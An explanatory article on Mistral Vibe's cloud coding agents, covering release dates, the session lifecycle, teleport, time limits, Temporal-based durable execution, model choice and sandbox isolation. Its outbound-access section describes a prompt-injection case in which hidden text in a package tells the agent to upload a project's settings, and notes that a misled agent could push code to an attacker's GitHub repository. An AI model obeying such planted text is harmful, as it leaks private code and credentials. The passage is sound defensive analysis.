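# Mistral Vibe's remote coding agents: cloud sessions that write code and open pull requests

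## What Mistral launched, and when each part became available

Mistral Vibe is a coding agent from Mistral AI, a French company that develops language models. It came out in December 2025 as a terminal program that worked on the developer's own machine. On 29 April 2026, Mistral announced remote agents for Vibe. A developer describes a task, and Vibe works on it on Mistral's servers and returns the result as a proposed change on GitHub, where many software teams keep their code. Mistral released the parts over several months, and their names changed during that time. A month after the announcement, the web interface was still not available to everyone.

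### One bug fix, by hand and by agent

Suppose a web shop's order form crashes whenever a customer picks 29 February as the delivery date. The shop's code is in a repository, a project folder that also records every past change. Customers use the version of the code usually named "main", so a careful developer leaves it alone while she experiments. She creates a branch, a separate line of work that starts as a copy of main, and corrects the date check there. Then she opens a pull request, a GitHub page that shows the lines she removed and added, so colleagues can comment on them before anyone merges the branch into main.

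Many teams check a pull request before merging it. With continuous integration (CI), a server builds the shop with the proposed change and runs the project's tests, which should now include one for 29 February. Branch protection is a set of GitHub rules that block changes to a branch until conditions are met, such as passing tests and a colleague's approval. Without such rules, anyone with write access can push an untested fix straight to main.

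A coding agent does the developer's share of this. It combines a language model, which only produces text, with a program that turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes a request to open a file or run the tests, the program does it and returns the output to the model, which then picks the next step. For the leap-day bug, the model might search the code for the date check, run the tests to see the crash, change a line and run the tests again. If they still fail, the model uses the error message in its next attempt. The terminal version of Vibe has tools for reading and changing files, running commands, searching code, keeping a to-do list and asking the user questions.

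*Sessions*, a page of Mistral's product documentation, describes the agent's loop as five steps: read, plan, act, report, ask. The loop repeats until the task reaches a natural stopping point, the agent has a question, or the run hits a limit. A remote run ends with a branch and a pull request, which are subject to the repository's branch protections and required tests, just as a colleague's work would be. The agent depends on a decent description of the problem. Mistral's *Get started with Vibe Code Web* recommends beginning with a small task and naming the file, the failing test or the expected behaviour. "The order form crashes on 29 February, add a test for it" is a better prompt than "Fix the order form".

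### Remote, asynchronous and autonomous

Remote means that the work runs on another machine, asynchronous means that the developer doesn't have to wait for it, and autonomous means that the agent acts without approval at each step. People often use these three words interchangeably.

An agent can be remote, autonomous or asynchronous without being the other two. If a developer logs in to a rented server, starts an agent there and approves each command, the agent is only remote. Mistral's *Introducing* (2025) mentions that the first Vibe CLI, the version for use in a terminal, had a setting that approved the agent's actions automatically, so it could act autonomously on an ordinary laptop. An agent that stops before every command and waits half a day for permission is asynchronous but not autonomous.

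A remote session is one run of Mistral's coding agent on Mistral's servers against one project, and it continues after the developer shuts the laptop. According to the general description in Mistral's *Vibe Code*, the agent edits files without asking by default but requests approval before sensitive actions such as shell commands. Mistral's *Limits and lifecycle*, which covers remote sessions specifically, still listed approvals for sensitive actions as a planned feature in mid-June 2026. At that point, the agent seems to have had more freedom in a remote session than in a terminal.

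### From the terminal to the cloud

Other companies had cloud agents well before Mistral. OpenAI released Codex as a cloud agent on 16 May 2025. GitHub followed on 19 May with a coding agent for Copilot, its AI assistant, and Google opened the public beta of its agent Jules on 20 May. Anthropic brought its terminal agent, Claude Code, to the web on 20 October 2025. All of them take a task, work on a copy of the repository away from the developer's machine, and return changes for review. *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one*, The Decoder's news report on the April launch, also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and the code editor company Cursor already had similar products.

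Mistral's own sequence looks like this:

| Date | Release |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | Vibe, a terminal program, together with the coding model Devstral 2 |
| 27 January 2026 | Vibe 2.0, now part of the paid plans |
| 28 April 2026 | The model Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| 29 April 2026 | Announcement of remote agents |
| 28 May 2026 | Vibe Code Web, a browser interface for remote sessions; the chatbot Le Chat becomes Vibe |
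| 6 October 2026 | The model Mistral Large 4, in public preview |
| Mid-November 2026 | Vibe Desktop, an app for macOS and Windows |

Most of these dates come from Mistral's *Changelog*, which has no April entry for remote agents and first mentions remote coding sessions in its 28 May entry. Mistral's news feed now dates the announcement 22 May, but copies of the post exist from 29 April, so 22 May cannot be the original date.

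Mistral released its terminal coding agent in December 2025, published the code under an open-source licence, and let people use the model free of charge for a while. The developer and blogger Simon Willison looked at the source code on the day of release and, in *mistralai/mistral-vibe* (2025), called the program a neat version of "the now standard terminal coding agent pattern".

Version 2.0 ended the free period. It added specialised subagents, which handle part of a task such as writing tests, and multiple-choice questions for when instructions were unclear. *Mistral Vibe 2.0*, in the French IT magazine LeMagIT, noted that Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Windsurf already supported all of these features. Mistral's cofounder Timothée Lacroix told VentureBeat at the time, in *A European AI challenger goes after GitHub Copilot*, that there was "still some story that needs to happen"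 on asynchronous work, meaning a natural way to run several tasks on the same code at once. Three months later, Mistral announced remote agents to address this.

### What Mistral promised in April

Mistral wrote that coding agents had mostly run on laptops and would now move to the cloud, run in parallel and notify the developer when they finished. Developers could start them from the Vibe CLI or a conversation in Le Chat. They could also "teleport" a running terminal session to the cloud, along with its history, task state and any approvals. While the agent worked, the developer would see its file changes, commands, progress and questions.

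Each session would run in a sandbox, a temporary environment isolated from other work, where the agent could make broad edits and install software. When it finished, the agent could open a pull request. Mistral also described connections to Linear and Jira for tracking tasks and bugs, Sentry for error reports from running software, and Slack and Teams for messages. It recommended the agents for frequent, well-defined jobs such as writing tests, updating dependencies (the outside software that a project relies on) and fixing bugs.

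The agents run on Medium 3.5, a model with 128 billion parameters and weights that anyone can download. It combines chat, reasoning and coding, which Mistral had previously split between models. Through Mistral's API, it costs $1.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $7.50 per million of output, almost four times the price of Devstral 2.

Mistral's post was not quite consistent about who could use the agents. Mistral wrote that it was now opening the launch of coding tasks from the web "to everyone", after first limiting it to its own staff and then to enterprise customers. But under "Get started", it tied remote agents to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans, so "everyone" probably did not include developers with free accounts.

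Early reactions provide little evidence of how well the remote agents worked. InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026) found a mostly positive response on X, including praise for the move from local to cloud sessions. But neither of the two posts it quoted described a finished remote session. In one, a developer liked the new model for configuration files and tests, and the other complained that the model cost too much for its size.

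### What people could use after the May launch

Mistral presented the web interface at its AI Now Summit on 28 May. According to Mistral's *Vibe gets to work* (2026), a new Code Mode let developers connect to GitHub, manage projects, start sessions and follow them through to a pull request in the browser. An extension for the code editor VS Code came out the same day. Mistral planned to let developers start sessions from Slack in June.

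But when the German technology site Heise tried the product a day later, it reported in *Mistral Vibe* (2026) that Vibe Code was "not yet publicly available" on the web. Heise wrote that it was available only as a terminal program and as the VS Code extension, and that Mistral planned to roll out the web version gradually. However, the same article also said that paying customers could use the teleport command to transfer a terminal session to the web application. Most likely, the web application existed and some customers could reach it through the terminal, but many could not yet open it directly in a browser. Heise described the start screen of the free version, so its test doesn't show what a paying customer saw there that day.

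Mistral's own documentation suggests that access opened in stages. In mid-June Mistral still described session limits as dependent on "rollout status", and it gave free users a small daily quota only where it had enabled access. So although Mistral launched the web interface on 28 May, some users will have got it later. By late October Mistral listed coding on the web as part of the Pro plan.

Some features Mistral promised in April took longer to arrive than the interface. The June documentation still listed notifications as a planned capability, seven weeks after Mistral had advertised agents that "notify you when they're done". It also listed controls to cancel or interrupt a session, and the ability to start one from Slack, as planned.

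Mistral released Mistral Large 4 on 6 October, but remote sessions still ran on Medium 3.5 in early November. At that time, Mistral still labelled remote sessions a public preview and warned in *Teleport from CLI to web* that features and limits could change before general availability.

Vibe Desktop then put local and remote sessions into one window. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Vibe gibt es jetzt als Desktop-App*, described it on 19 November as Mistral's counterpart to the desktop apps from OpenAI and Anthropic. The app can run several tasks on the same repository, each in its own working folder so that their changes do not conflict. He could not find which plan the app requires in the documentation or on the product page. By late November, Mistral's *Choose Work or Code* listed the web, mobile, desktop, code editor and terminal as places to launch a remote session.

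### One name for several products

Until 28 May 2026, "Vibe" meant Mistral's coding agent. Since then it has also been the name of Mistral's whole assistant, formerly Le Chat, which handles email, research and documents too. The Decoder's *Mistral rebrands LeChat as Vibe* immediately pointed out the confusion. Articles about Vibe from March describe a terminal program, but those from July may be about the assistant's other uses instead.

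The assistant started with three modes: Chat, Work and Code. According to Mistral's *Vibe*, the company began merging Chat into Work on 22 September, leaving Work for office tasks and Code for software. Within Code, the Vibe CLI and the VS Code extension work on the developer's machine. Vibe Code Web is the browser interface for remote sessions, and Vibe Desktop supports both local and remote sessions.

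### Plans and prices

The dollar prices hardly changed during 2026. Pro cost $14.99 a month and Team $24.99 per user in January, and Mistral's *Pricing* listed the same prices, before tax, in late October. Enterprise customers negotiate their own terms. In May, The Decoder gave euro prices of €14.99 and €24.99 without tax, while Heise's *Mistral's chatbot is now called "Vibe" and gains new capabilities* gave €17.99 and €29.99, which are the same prices with 20% tax added.

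Mistral was cheap for individuals compared with its rivals, but not especially cheap for teams. In January, LeMagIT reported that Claude Code cost $17 a month for one person and $20 per seat for a team, while GitHub Copilot cost $19 per seat for businesses or $39 for large enterprises.

It is harder to establish how much work a subscription buys. The Decoder complained in May that Mistral expressed most limits as multiples of the free plan, such as up to six times as many messages, without saying what the free plan allowed. It also found that the extra ten euros for Team bought storage and administrative tools but no additional usage. In June, Mistral published a limit of 100 remote sessions a day for paying users, though few people will get near it. The monthly usage allowance, which is shared between Vibe Code, the developer platform Studio and Mistral's API, looks like the tighter constraint.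 Once a customer has used it up, work can stop until the next billing period unless the account allows pay-as-you-go charges.

Sources disagree on whether the free plan includes remote sessions. Heise wrote in May that it did not, and TechRadar's *Mistral Vibe review* concluded the same in the summer. Mistral's June documentation allowed free users two sessions a day where Mistral had enabled access. In October, the pricing page listed "limited coding sessions" under the free plan, but its FAQ mentioned only coding in the terminal. In November, Cornelißen read the product page as excluding agents from the free plan. Some free users may well have had access at some point. Teleport officially requires a paid account, and anyone who wants to rely on remote sessions should probably budget for Pro.

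## How a remote session runs, from prompt to branch

A remote session starts from a project, which in Vibe Code Web is a named group of one or more GitHub repositories belonging to the same GitHub user or organisation. A developer therefore can't combine her employer's repositories with those from her private account in one project. When she starts a session, Mistral creates a sandbox where the agent works on copies of the project's repositories. Mistral defines the session as the sandbox, the agent's loop and the resulting branch or pull request together.

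### Terminal sessions, remote sessions and CI jobs

In a terminal session, the Vibe CLI works on files on the developer's machine. It can also use anything that machine can access, such as a test database or a licence key kept outside the repository. A remote session normally has only what is on GitHub, so Mistral recommends the terminal or VS Code for tasks that need local files, local passwords or particular hardware.

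All versions of Vibe Code share a core engine, but their tools and prompts can differ, according to Mistral's *Choose CLI, VS Code, web, or Desktop sessions* as of late November. A setting that works in the terminal may have no effect on a remote session.

A CI job also runs on someone else's server, but it only executes commands that a person wrote in advance. If the leap-day test fails, the job reports the failure and stops. A remote session would look for the cause, change the code and try again, and it can ask the developer questions along the way.

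Vibe can also run inside a CI job. The command `vibe --prompt` gives the terminal program one task and runs it without a conversation. The README of the open-source Vibe CLI lists options to cap such a run by number of turns, tokens or dollars. This is a terminal session on a CI server, not a remote session, and Vibe Code Web had no equivalent in late November. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.11.1* records that, since the release of 28 May, these runs no longer approve the agent's actions automatically, so scripts that rely on automatic approval have to request it explicitly.

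### From the first prompt to the pull request

To fix the leap-day bug remotely, the developer opens the shop's project in the browser, clicks "New session", chooses the branch to start from and describes the problem. Mistral creates the sandbox, and the agent clones the repository, downloading a full copy with its history. Cloning a large repository can take a while. If cloning fails, Mistral advises retrying or using a smaller repository or branch.

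Then the agent begins its loop of reading, planning, acting, reporting and asking. Each command and its output appear in the session view. The agent asks a question only when it needs an answer. Suppose the shop also sells yearly subscriptions, and a customer starts one on 29 February. The agent can't determine from the code whether the next payment should be due on 28 February or 1 March, so a good agent would stop and ask.

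Every file the agent opens and every test result adds to the text the model has to process. Mistral gives Medium 3.5 a context window of 256,000 tokens, the most text it can handle at once. When a terminal session gets close to its model's limit, Vibe has a model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary, which Mistral calls compaction. Remote sessions probably do the same, since they share the same engine. In a very long session, the summary may therefore reduce an instruction from the first hour to a single line or omit it.

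The session view also lists the files the agent has touched and has a box for replies and new instructions. When the agent finishes, it pushes the branch, uploading its commits (saved sets of changes) to GitHub, and then opens a pull request that describes the work. Mistral's November documentation on teleport calls this a draft pull request, GitHub's label for a proposal that isn't ready to merge.

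If a colleague then comments that the new date check ignores time zones, the developer can paste the comment into the session, and the agent will continue working in the same sandbox and branch. She can do the same with the error output of a failed CI job.

In mid-June, Mistral listed four states for a session:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Active | The agent is thinking, editing code or running a command |
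| Waiting for input | The agent has asked a question and paused |
| Idle | The agent has finished its step and has no new instruction |
| Stopped | The session has ended |

A stopped session has one of three end states. "Timed out" means it reached a time limit, and "error" means the sandbox setup or the agent failed. "Completed" means only that the agent reached a natural stopping point. An agent that gave up on a failing test could presumably get this label too, so the developer still has to check the pull request.

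It is less clear when an idle session becomes completed, but it most likely stays open until the inactivity limit. Opening a pull request doesn't close the session, and in June users had no button to stop it.

When the session ends, Mistral deletes the sandbox, and any work the agent hasn't pushed to GitHub is lost. The developer can still read the session's history for as long as her plan keeps it, but she can't restart the session. If the time-zone comment arrives the next day, she can start a new session from the old branch, though she may have to explain the background again. Her colleagues can see the branch and the pull request, but they can't take over the session, because in June sessions were visible only to the person who started them.

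### Mistral's own example: a security fix

In early December, Mistral showed a complete run on Vibe's product page. The example is the company's own, so it shows what a smooth session should look like but isn't evidence of how often sessions go this well.

In the example, a company has a service that makes thumbnail images of web pages. Users paste in an address, and the service fetches the page. The service runs on a server rented from Amazon, and such servers can request temporary credentials from a special internal address. The company's red team, staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses, pasted in an address that led back into the company's infrastructure and got the service to fetch those credentials. This kind of attack is called server-side request forgery, or SSRF.

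The user first discusses the attack with Vibe in a chat and then opens a code session. The prompt names the folder, asks for a fetcher that can't reach internal addresses even through redirects, and requests tests and a pull request. The agent then takes seven actions:

1. It searches the folder for code that makes web requests, and finds the fetcher and two call sites.
2. It reads the fetcher and confirms that nothing checks where a request goes.
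3. It writes a function that looks up the numerical address behind a web address and rejects internal ones.
4. It makes the fetcher repeat this check at every redirect. The fetcher also has to connect to exactly the address that it checked, since an attacker could otherwise change the answer between the check and the connection.
5. It writes eight tests. Seven try different attacks, and one makes sure that an ordinary public page still works.
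6. It runs the test suite, and 61 tests pass.
7. It creates a branch, commits and pushes the work, and opens pull request number 481.

The first two actions are the "read" part of the loop, and the others are "act". The plan is visible only in the order of the steps. The agent never has to ask anything, and nothing fails, though in ordinary work the sixth action would often produce an error and send the agent back to the third. The same seven actions could take place in a terminal session, but there the agent would edit the developer's own copy of the code.

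The pull request changes three files, probably the fetcher, the file with the new function and a file of tests. If so, the agent left the two call sites unchanged, and a reviewer would still need to check that they send their requests through the fetcher. If they make their own requests, the hole is still open.

The pull request also solves only part of the company's problem. In the chat, Vibe had listed four remedies in order of impact, and the code change was third. The first two were a stricter setting on the Amazon servers and the cancellation of the stolen credentials, both of which require someone with access to the company's Amazon account. The attackers in this case were colleagues, but if they had been criminals, merging pull request 481 would have left them with working credentials.

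### Starting from the browser or the terminal

Besides using the "New session" button, a developer can start a remote session from the Vibe CLI in two ways. The first is to put an ampersand before a prompt, as in `& fix the failing tests`. Vibe sends that one task to a sandbox and prints a link to the session, and the developer can keep using the terminal for other work. The second is to type `/teleport` during a terminal session, which moves the current task to a remote session.

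The ampersand is better for a separate job, such as writing a missing test she notices while working on something else. Teleport makes sense when she and the agent have already narrowed down a problem but the remaining work will take longer than she wants to keep her laptop open.

Mistral has added a few more ways to start a session, including from the desktop app. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.14.1* records a June release that made teleport available in other code editors that can connect to Vibe. According to Mistral's *Vibe Code Web for Slack*, starting a session from a Slack thread was still in "progressive rollout" at the end of November.

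### What teleport moves, and what it leaves behind

Mistral promised in April that history, task state and approvals would all carry over, and the 28 May post repeated the promise for history and approvals.

By 8 November, Mistral's description was more modest. According to its documentation from that date, Vibe starts the remote session with a summary of the conversation and the code from the current branch and commit, including uncommitted changes. Mistral didn't mention approvals.

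Suppose the developer told the agent an hour ago to leave the payment code alone because a colleague is rewriting it. A summary focused on the date bug might leave this out. The developer can quickly repeat such instructions in the remote session after teleporting.

Including uncommitted changes is useful because people tend to teleport in the middle of a task. Teleport seems to have left these changes out for a while, so some developers may have teleported without their latest edits. According to the release notes of 28 May, teleport to Vibe Code Web "now carries the working diff and last commit", as an older version had done. The working diff is the set of changes since the last commit.

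Teleport has several requirements. As of November, the developer needs:

- an API key from a Pro, Team or Enterprise account
- a folder under the version-control program Git, with a copy on GitHub and a branch checked out
- Mistral's GitHub app on that repository
- a terminal session that uses a model from Mistral's API

The last requirement excludes people who run a model on their own computer, unless they switch models first. If some commits exist only on the laptop, Vibe asks before pushing them to GitHub and cancels the teleport if the developer declines. She also has to choose a project for a repository the first time she teleports from it.

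Teleport can't move a session from the cloud back to the terminal. The May post described it as moving a live session "between your terminal and the cloud", which suggests that it worked in both directions. But in mid-June Mistral listed moving sessions back to the terminal as a planned feature, and in November it still described teleport as one-way. A developer who wants to finish the work herself can download the agent's branch with Git and start a new terminal session on it, though the new session won't include the earlier conversation.

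### Time limits, and a test suite that takes four minutes

Mistral has published these limits for remote sessions:

| Limit | Value | Date of the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a session | 24 hours | 8 November 2026 |
| Waiting for the developer's reply | 3 hours | 8 November 2026 |
| A single command | 30 seconds | 8 November 2026 |
| Sessions at the same time | Depends on the plan | 8 November 2026 |
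| Sessions per day, paid plans | 100 | Mid-June 2026 |
| Sessions per day, free plan | 2, where Mistral has enabled access | Mid-June 2026 |

Few tasks suitable for an agent should need the full 24 hours. The three-hour limit will probably cause problems more often. If a developer starts a session at six in the evening and the agent asks about the renewal date at 6:20 but gets no reply, the session times out at 9:20. By the next morning, the sandbox is gone, along with any work the agent hadn't pushed. For an overnight task, it is safer to answer likely questions in the prompt, or to tell the agent to pick the simplest option and explain its choice in the pull request.

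The 30-second limit is the strangest of the three. Mistral's June list of session limits did not include it, and it fits poorly with a product for long tasks. Many ordinary commands take longer, such as installing a large project's dependencies, which may well be necessary in a fresh sandbox.

Suppose the web shop's test suite takes four minutes. If the agent runs it as one ordinary command, it hits the time limit after 30 seconds, and the agent never gets the final result. Mistral lists only the length of the limit, not whether the sandbox then kills the command or lets it continue unobserved.

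The same four-minute suite could finish in the terminal. Mistral's *Configuration reference*, as of late November, says developers can set a default time limit for shell commands of up to 300 seconds, or more if they also raise the maximum. In May, Context7, a site that summarises software documentation, gave 300 seconds as the default in Vibe's open-source command tool. The 30-second limit therefore probably comes from the software that Mistral runs around its sandboxes, not from the part of Vibe that anyone can download.

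The agent can get around the limit by running only the tests for the date check, which may take seconds but would miss a bug that the fix causes elsewhere in the shop. It can also split the suite into groups that each take less than 30 seconds. A four-minute suite would need more than eight groups, since each group also needs time to start up.

Another option is to run the tests in the background. The agent starts the suite, gets control back immediately and checks the output later. The terminal version allows this by default. It would solve the problem if it also works in remote sessions, but Mistral has documented it only for the terminal.

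The most dependable solution is for the agent to run the quick, relevant tests in the sandbox and open the pull request, leaving the full suite to the team's CI server. If something fails, the developer has to come back and paste the output into the session. The agent is then no longer working entirely on its own, but this approach doesn't depend on undocumented behaviour. It also suits the sandbox's purpose, because Mistral's *Sandbox environment* rules out heavy build pipelines and other long computations.

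### How a long session can survive a crash

An agent that works for hours depends on many things that can fail, including the server that controls it and its connections to the model and GitHub. An ordinary program keeps its progress in memory, so a restart after two hours would erase that progress.

Mistral handles this problem with Workflows, a product for running long processes with many steps. In April, it wrote that it used Workflows to bring Vibe into Le Chat. Workflows builds on Temporal's "durable execution engine", which Netflix and Stripe also use. Mistral added features for AI, such as showing a model's answer as it is produced. In late November, Workflows was still in public preview.

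Durable execution means that the system records the result of each step as soon as the step finishes. If the server crashes, another server restarts the program from the beginning, using the recorded results instead of repeating those steps. The program runs normally from the first step that has no recorded result.

For the leap-day bug, the server might crash after the agent has searched the code, read the date check and received a suggested fix from the model. The new server reads these three results from the record within moments and continues with the edit. Without the record, the model would have to generate the fix again, at extra cost, and the new fix might well be different.

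This difference explains why Workflows requires the workflow, the part of the program that decides the order of steps, to be deterministic. Given the same inputs, it must always make the same decisions. Otherwise the second server might take a path that doesn't match the record. Language models aren't predictable in this way, so a call to a model belongs in an activity, Mistral's term for a step that does the actual work, such as calling an outside service or processing a file. The system records what the activity returned, and it doesn't matter whether a second attempt would return the same thing.

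Durable execution also helps with waiting. InfoQ's article on Workflows (2026) described how a process can pause for a person's approval without using computing power and resume when the answer comes. This seems well suited to a remote session waiting for a reply. The three-hour limit probably exists because the sandbox, unlike a paused workflow, occupies a machine while it waits.

Mistral's April statement covered only the route through Le Chat, but the release notes of the Vibe CLI suggest that remote sessions themselves ran as Temporal workflows. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.9.0*, from April, mentions that Vibe removed duplicates caused by "continue-as-new" from its list of remote sessions. In Temporal, "continue-as-new" closes a workflow that has built up a long record and starts a new one with the current state, which could make the same session appear twice in the list.

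The notes for two May releases are more explicit. Temporal normally retries a failed step, which helps after a dropped connection but not if, say, the API key is invalid. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.9.4* describes a fix that lets programs running Vibe's agent loop "from a Temporal activity" signal that a retry is useless. NewReleases' *pypi mistral-vibe 2.9.5* extends the fix to errors from smaller activities within the loop. Mistral is the obvious candidate for running Vibe this way, though anyone can do so because the code is open source. These notes are good evidence that remote sessions ran Vibe's ordinary agent loop under Temporal's control last spring, but Mistral may have changed the design since then.

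They also leave open how much work would be lost in a crash. The agent would lose at most one step if the system records every model call and command separately, but it might have to repeat much more if the system records only the loop as a whole. The mention of smaller activities makes separate recording more likely.

In either case, the record protects only the process that controls the agent. The edited files are in the sandbox. If it fails, work the agent has already pushed to GitHub is safe, but even a complete record of past steps can't restore the rest. This may be why sessions can still end in an "error" state, and why a developer can't resume a session after its sandbox is gone.

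Mistral describes two other features in confusingly similar terms. Vibe Code Web can write and deploy a workflow for a customer, in which case the workflow is the agent's output. Mistral's *Durable Agents* describes how customers can run their own agents inside Workflows. By late November, Mistral was about to retire that feature, but nothing links the feature to Vibe's remote sessions.

### Which model does the work

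Remote sessions ran on Medium 3.5 when Mistral launched them. Since then, Mistral has published several statements about models that don't fit together.

In mid-June, the model a remote session used depended on where the session started. Sessions started in the browser used Medium 3.5, while those started in the terminal used the Mistral model the developer had selected there, or Medium 3.5 if she had selected another company's model. But according to the teleport documentation of 8 November, remote sessions run on Medium 3.5 "regardless of the local model". Either Mistral removed the choice between June and November, or one of the two descriptions was wrong.

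When Mistral Large 4 came out on 6 October, Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported that it would become the default in all Mistral products, including Vibe, within weeks and after a round of tests. This has happened in the terminal, where Mistral's *Configuration* listed Large 4 as the default model of the Vibe CLI in late November. The security example on the product page is also labelled "Mistral Large 4". It includes a database query covering dates up to 15 November, so Mistral probably made the example after the teleport documentation of 8 November.

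This evidence doesn't establish which model remote sessions use. The terminal has its own model setting, and a label on a marketing page doesn't show which model a customer's session gets. Medium 3.5 is the last model Mistral has explicitly confirmed for remote sessions. Given what Mistral announced in October, it is quite possible that the company has since switched them to Large 4, but there is no direct evidence yet.

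Someone who uses teleport may therefore work with Large 4 in the terminal, like what it does, and then hand the task to Medium 3.5, an older and smaller model, without noticing. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, roughly eight times as many as Medium 3.5, though it uses only 49 billion of them at a time.

It is hard to say how much worse the result would be, because Mistral advertised the two models with different tests. It reported 77.6% for Medium 3.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which uses real bugs from open-source projects. For Large 4, it reported 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a terminal, and 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which also measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the change. Large 4's lower scores come from harder tests and don't mean that it is the weaker model. Until Mistral confirms a switch, a developer with a difficult task may prefer to keep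 it in the terminal, where she can choose Large 4.

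## What the sandbox isolates, and where the code goes

Mistral calls each remote session's sandbox isolated. That can mean protecting the developer's laptop from the agent, one session from another, the sandbox and the internet from each other, or the code from people who shouldn't have it. As of 1 December 2026, Mistral's documented design protected the laptop and other sessions well and blocked incoming connections, but it did much less to stop code from leaving the sandbox.

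### What the sandbox keeps apart

The sandbox runs on Mistral's servers and, according to Mistral, can't reach the developer's machine, files or shell. If the agent deletes the wrong folder while fixing the leap-day bug, it deletes a copy, whereas in a terminal session it could delete the developer's own files.

Teleport sends uncommitted changes to the cloud, and these can include sensitive data. If a developer has typed a real database password into a settings file for a quick test, the password may be sent along with the other edits. It's worth checking the changes before teleporting.

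Each session gets a sandbox that no other session or user shares. Two sessions can still make conflicting changes, since both can write to the same GitHub repository. If one corrects the date check while the other reorganises the same file, someone will have to reconcile the two branches.

Nobody can connect to the sandbox from the public internet, so an attacker can't break into the half-finished shop the agent is running there. The developer can't open it in her browser either. The agent has to test the order form from inside the sandbox. A test that waits for a payment company to call the shop back would probably fail.

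The agent can make outbound calls to public websites and services. Mistral limits the rate of these calls, which partly protects other people's servers from an agent stuck in a loop. The limit does very little to prevent code from being sent out, because the sandbox contains a full copy of the repository.

### What the sandbox contains

The sandbox starts from a default Linux image, a ready-made system that includes a shell, Git, and common programming languages with their package managers, which download and install dependencies. Mistral updates the image from time to time, so the versions of these tools can change. If the shop works with only one version of Python, the developer should state that version in the repository.

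The agent installs everything else during the session. As of 1 December, users couldn't supply their own image, so every new session starts from the same baseline and may have to repeat installations.

A sandbox is useful for installing software, because packages contain code by strangers and some run commands as soon as the agent installs them. A malicious package in a remote session can't get at the passwords saved on the developer's laptop, but it could read the shop's code and any credentials in the sandbox.

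Mistral puts few credentials in the sandbox. The main one is a GitHub token, which lets the agent work on the selected repositories. The sandbox also contains variables with the session ID, repository address and branch name. Mistral advises developers to treat the sandbox like a CI job, use only test credentials or ones with minimal rights, and keep production secrets out of it.

### Outbound access

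Mistral gives the sandbox outbound internet access by default so that the agent can download missing packages and look up how libraries work. Mistral mentions an "egress policy" (rules for outgoing traffic) but doesn't list any sites that the policy blocks. As of 1 December, users couldn't set an allowlist to restrict the sandbox to sites they had approved.

A package's instructions could contain hidden text telling the agent to upload the shop's settings to an unfamiliar address, an attack called prompt injection. With a strict allowlist, the upload would fail even if the agent obeyed. Without one, the developer depends on the agent to ignore the text or on Mistral to block the address. A rate limit would hardly help, since a stolen token is a short string and a small shop's code may take up only a few megabytes.

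Mistral's competitors started with tighter defaults for internet access. At first, OpenAI's Codex had no internet access while it worked. OpenAI made access optional in June 2025 but left it off by default, and users who turned it on could restrict it to chosen sites. GitHub put Copilot's coding agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist, which administrators could change. Claude Code on the web started with access to a list of approved sites, and users could choose a different list. These settings are from 2025 and may have changed since.

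Mistral's default is more convenient because installations are less likely to fail on a blocked site. The risk may be small for a public open-source project, but the missing allowlist is a good reason for a company with private code to prefer another product or its own sandbox.

An allowlist reduces the number of ways code can leave the sandbox, but a misled agent could still misuse the sites it allows. Most coding agents need GitHub, for instance, and an attacker can have an account there too. If the list allows all of GitHub, the agent may be able to send code to the attacker's repository.

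### When the project needs a private database

Suppose the shop's order tests use a test database inside the company's network. The remote sandbox can call public services, but it is outside that network and can't reach the database. One bug fix wouldn't justify opening the database to the internet.

The agent would need a password even for a database that the sandbox can reach. In June, Mistral listed project-level secrets, environment variables and setup scripts as planned features. The December description of the sandbox still listed custom configuration as a future capability. Mistral sensibly advises using test credentials, but there was no documented place to store them.

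The developer could commit the password to the repository or paste it into the prompt. In the repository, it would stay in the project's history, where everyone with access to the code could find it. In the prompt, it would become part of the session history, which Mistral keeps after deleting the sandbox. She should do either only with a password that gives no access to anything important and that she can revoke afterwards.

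In 2025, Codex had a partial solution to this problem. Users could store secrets for a setup script, and OpenAI removed them before the agent started work. The script could use a password to download a private package without exposing the password to the agent. But this wouldn't help if a test needed the password while the agent was working.

For the leap-day bug, the agent can often avoid the company's database. It could install a small database in the sandbox, fill it with invented orders and run the tests against that. This would be enough to check whether the form accepts 29 February, but it wouldn't reveal that some old orders in the real database store their dates in a different format.

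Private dependencies cause similar trouble. If the shop uses an internal library, the sandbox may not have permission to download it. If the library's repository belongs to the same GitHub organisation, the developer can add it to the project, and the agent can try to build the library from source. Otherwise, she can leave the affected tests to the team's CI server, which may already have the right credentials, or do the work in a terminal session.

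### When the project needs a GPU

Developers train AI models on graphics processors (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Suppose the shop trains a model that recommends products, and training crashes after an hour because the GPU runs out of memory.

Mistral warned in June that commands may fail because the sandbox has no GPU. By December it had also ruled out large model training and other long computations, and said processor, memory and disk quotas could vary by plan.

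The agent could still read the training code, find a likely cause and test parts of the program on an ordinary processor with a tiny dataset. These tests might catch a wrong file name or a data-loading mistake, but they couldn't confirm that the full run now fits into the GPU's memory, so the fix in the pull request would be an educated guess.

The sandbox needs different hardware, so the planned support for secrets wouldn't solve this. The simplest solution is to run the Vibe CLI on a machine with the GPU, where the agent can repeat the failing command and check the fix.

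### The technology underneath, and Koyeb

Mistral describes how the sandbox behaves but not what separates it from other customers' sandboxes. Two common ways to separate them are containers and microVMs. Containers on one server share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape its container. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, which adds another barrier against escape.

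Mistral calls the sandbox "single-tenant", which means only one session uses it at a time. The physical server underneath may still run sandboxes for many customers.

The sandbox technology may come from Koyeb, a cloud company that offers sandboxes for agents. On 17 February 2026, Koyeb (2026) announced an agreement to join Mistral, subject to closing conditions. It expected its platform to become a core part of Mistral Compute, Mistral's infrastructure business, and planned to put more work into sandboxes. At the time, Koyeb ran tens of thousands of applications on servers in ten locations worldwide.

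There is no confirmed link between Koyeb and Vibe's remote sessions. Koyeb doesn't mention Vibe in its announcement, and Mistral doesn't mention Koyeb in its descriptions of the sandbox. The timing fits, since Mistral announced the remote agents in the spring, but its developers and enterprise customers had the system before the public launch, so an earlier version may well predate the deal.

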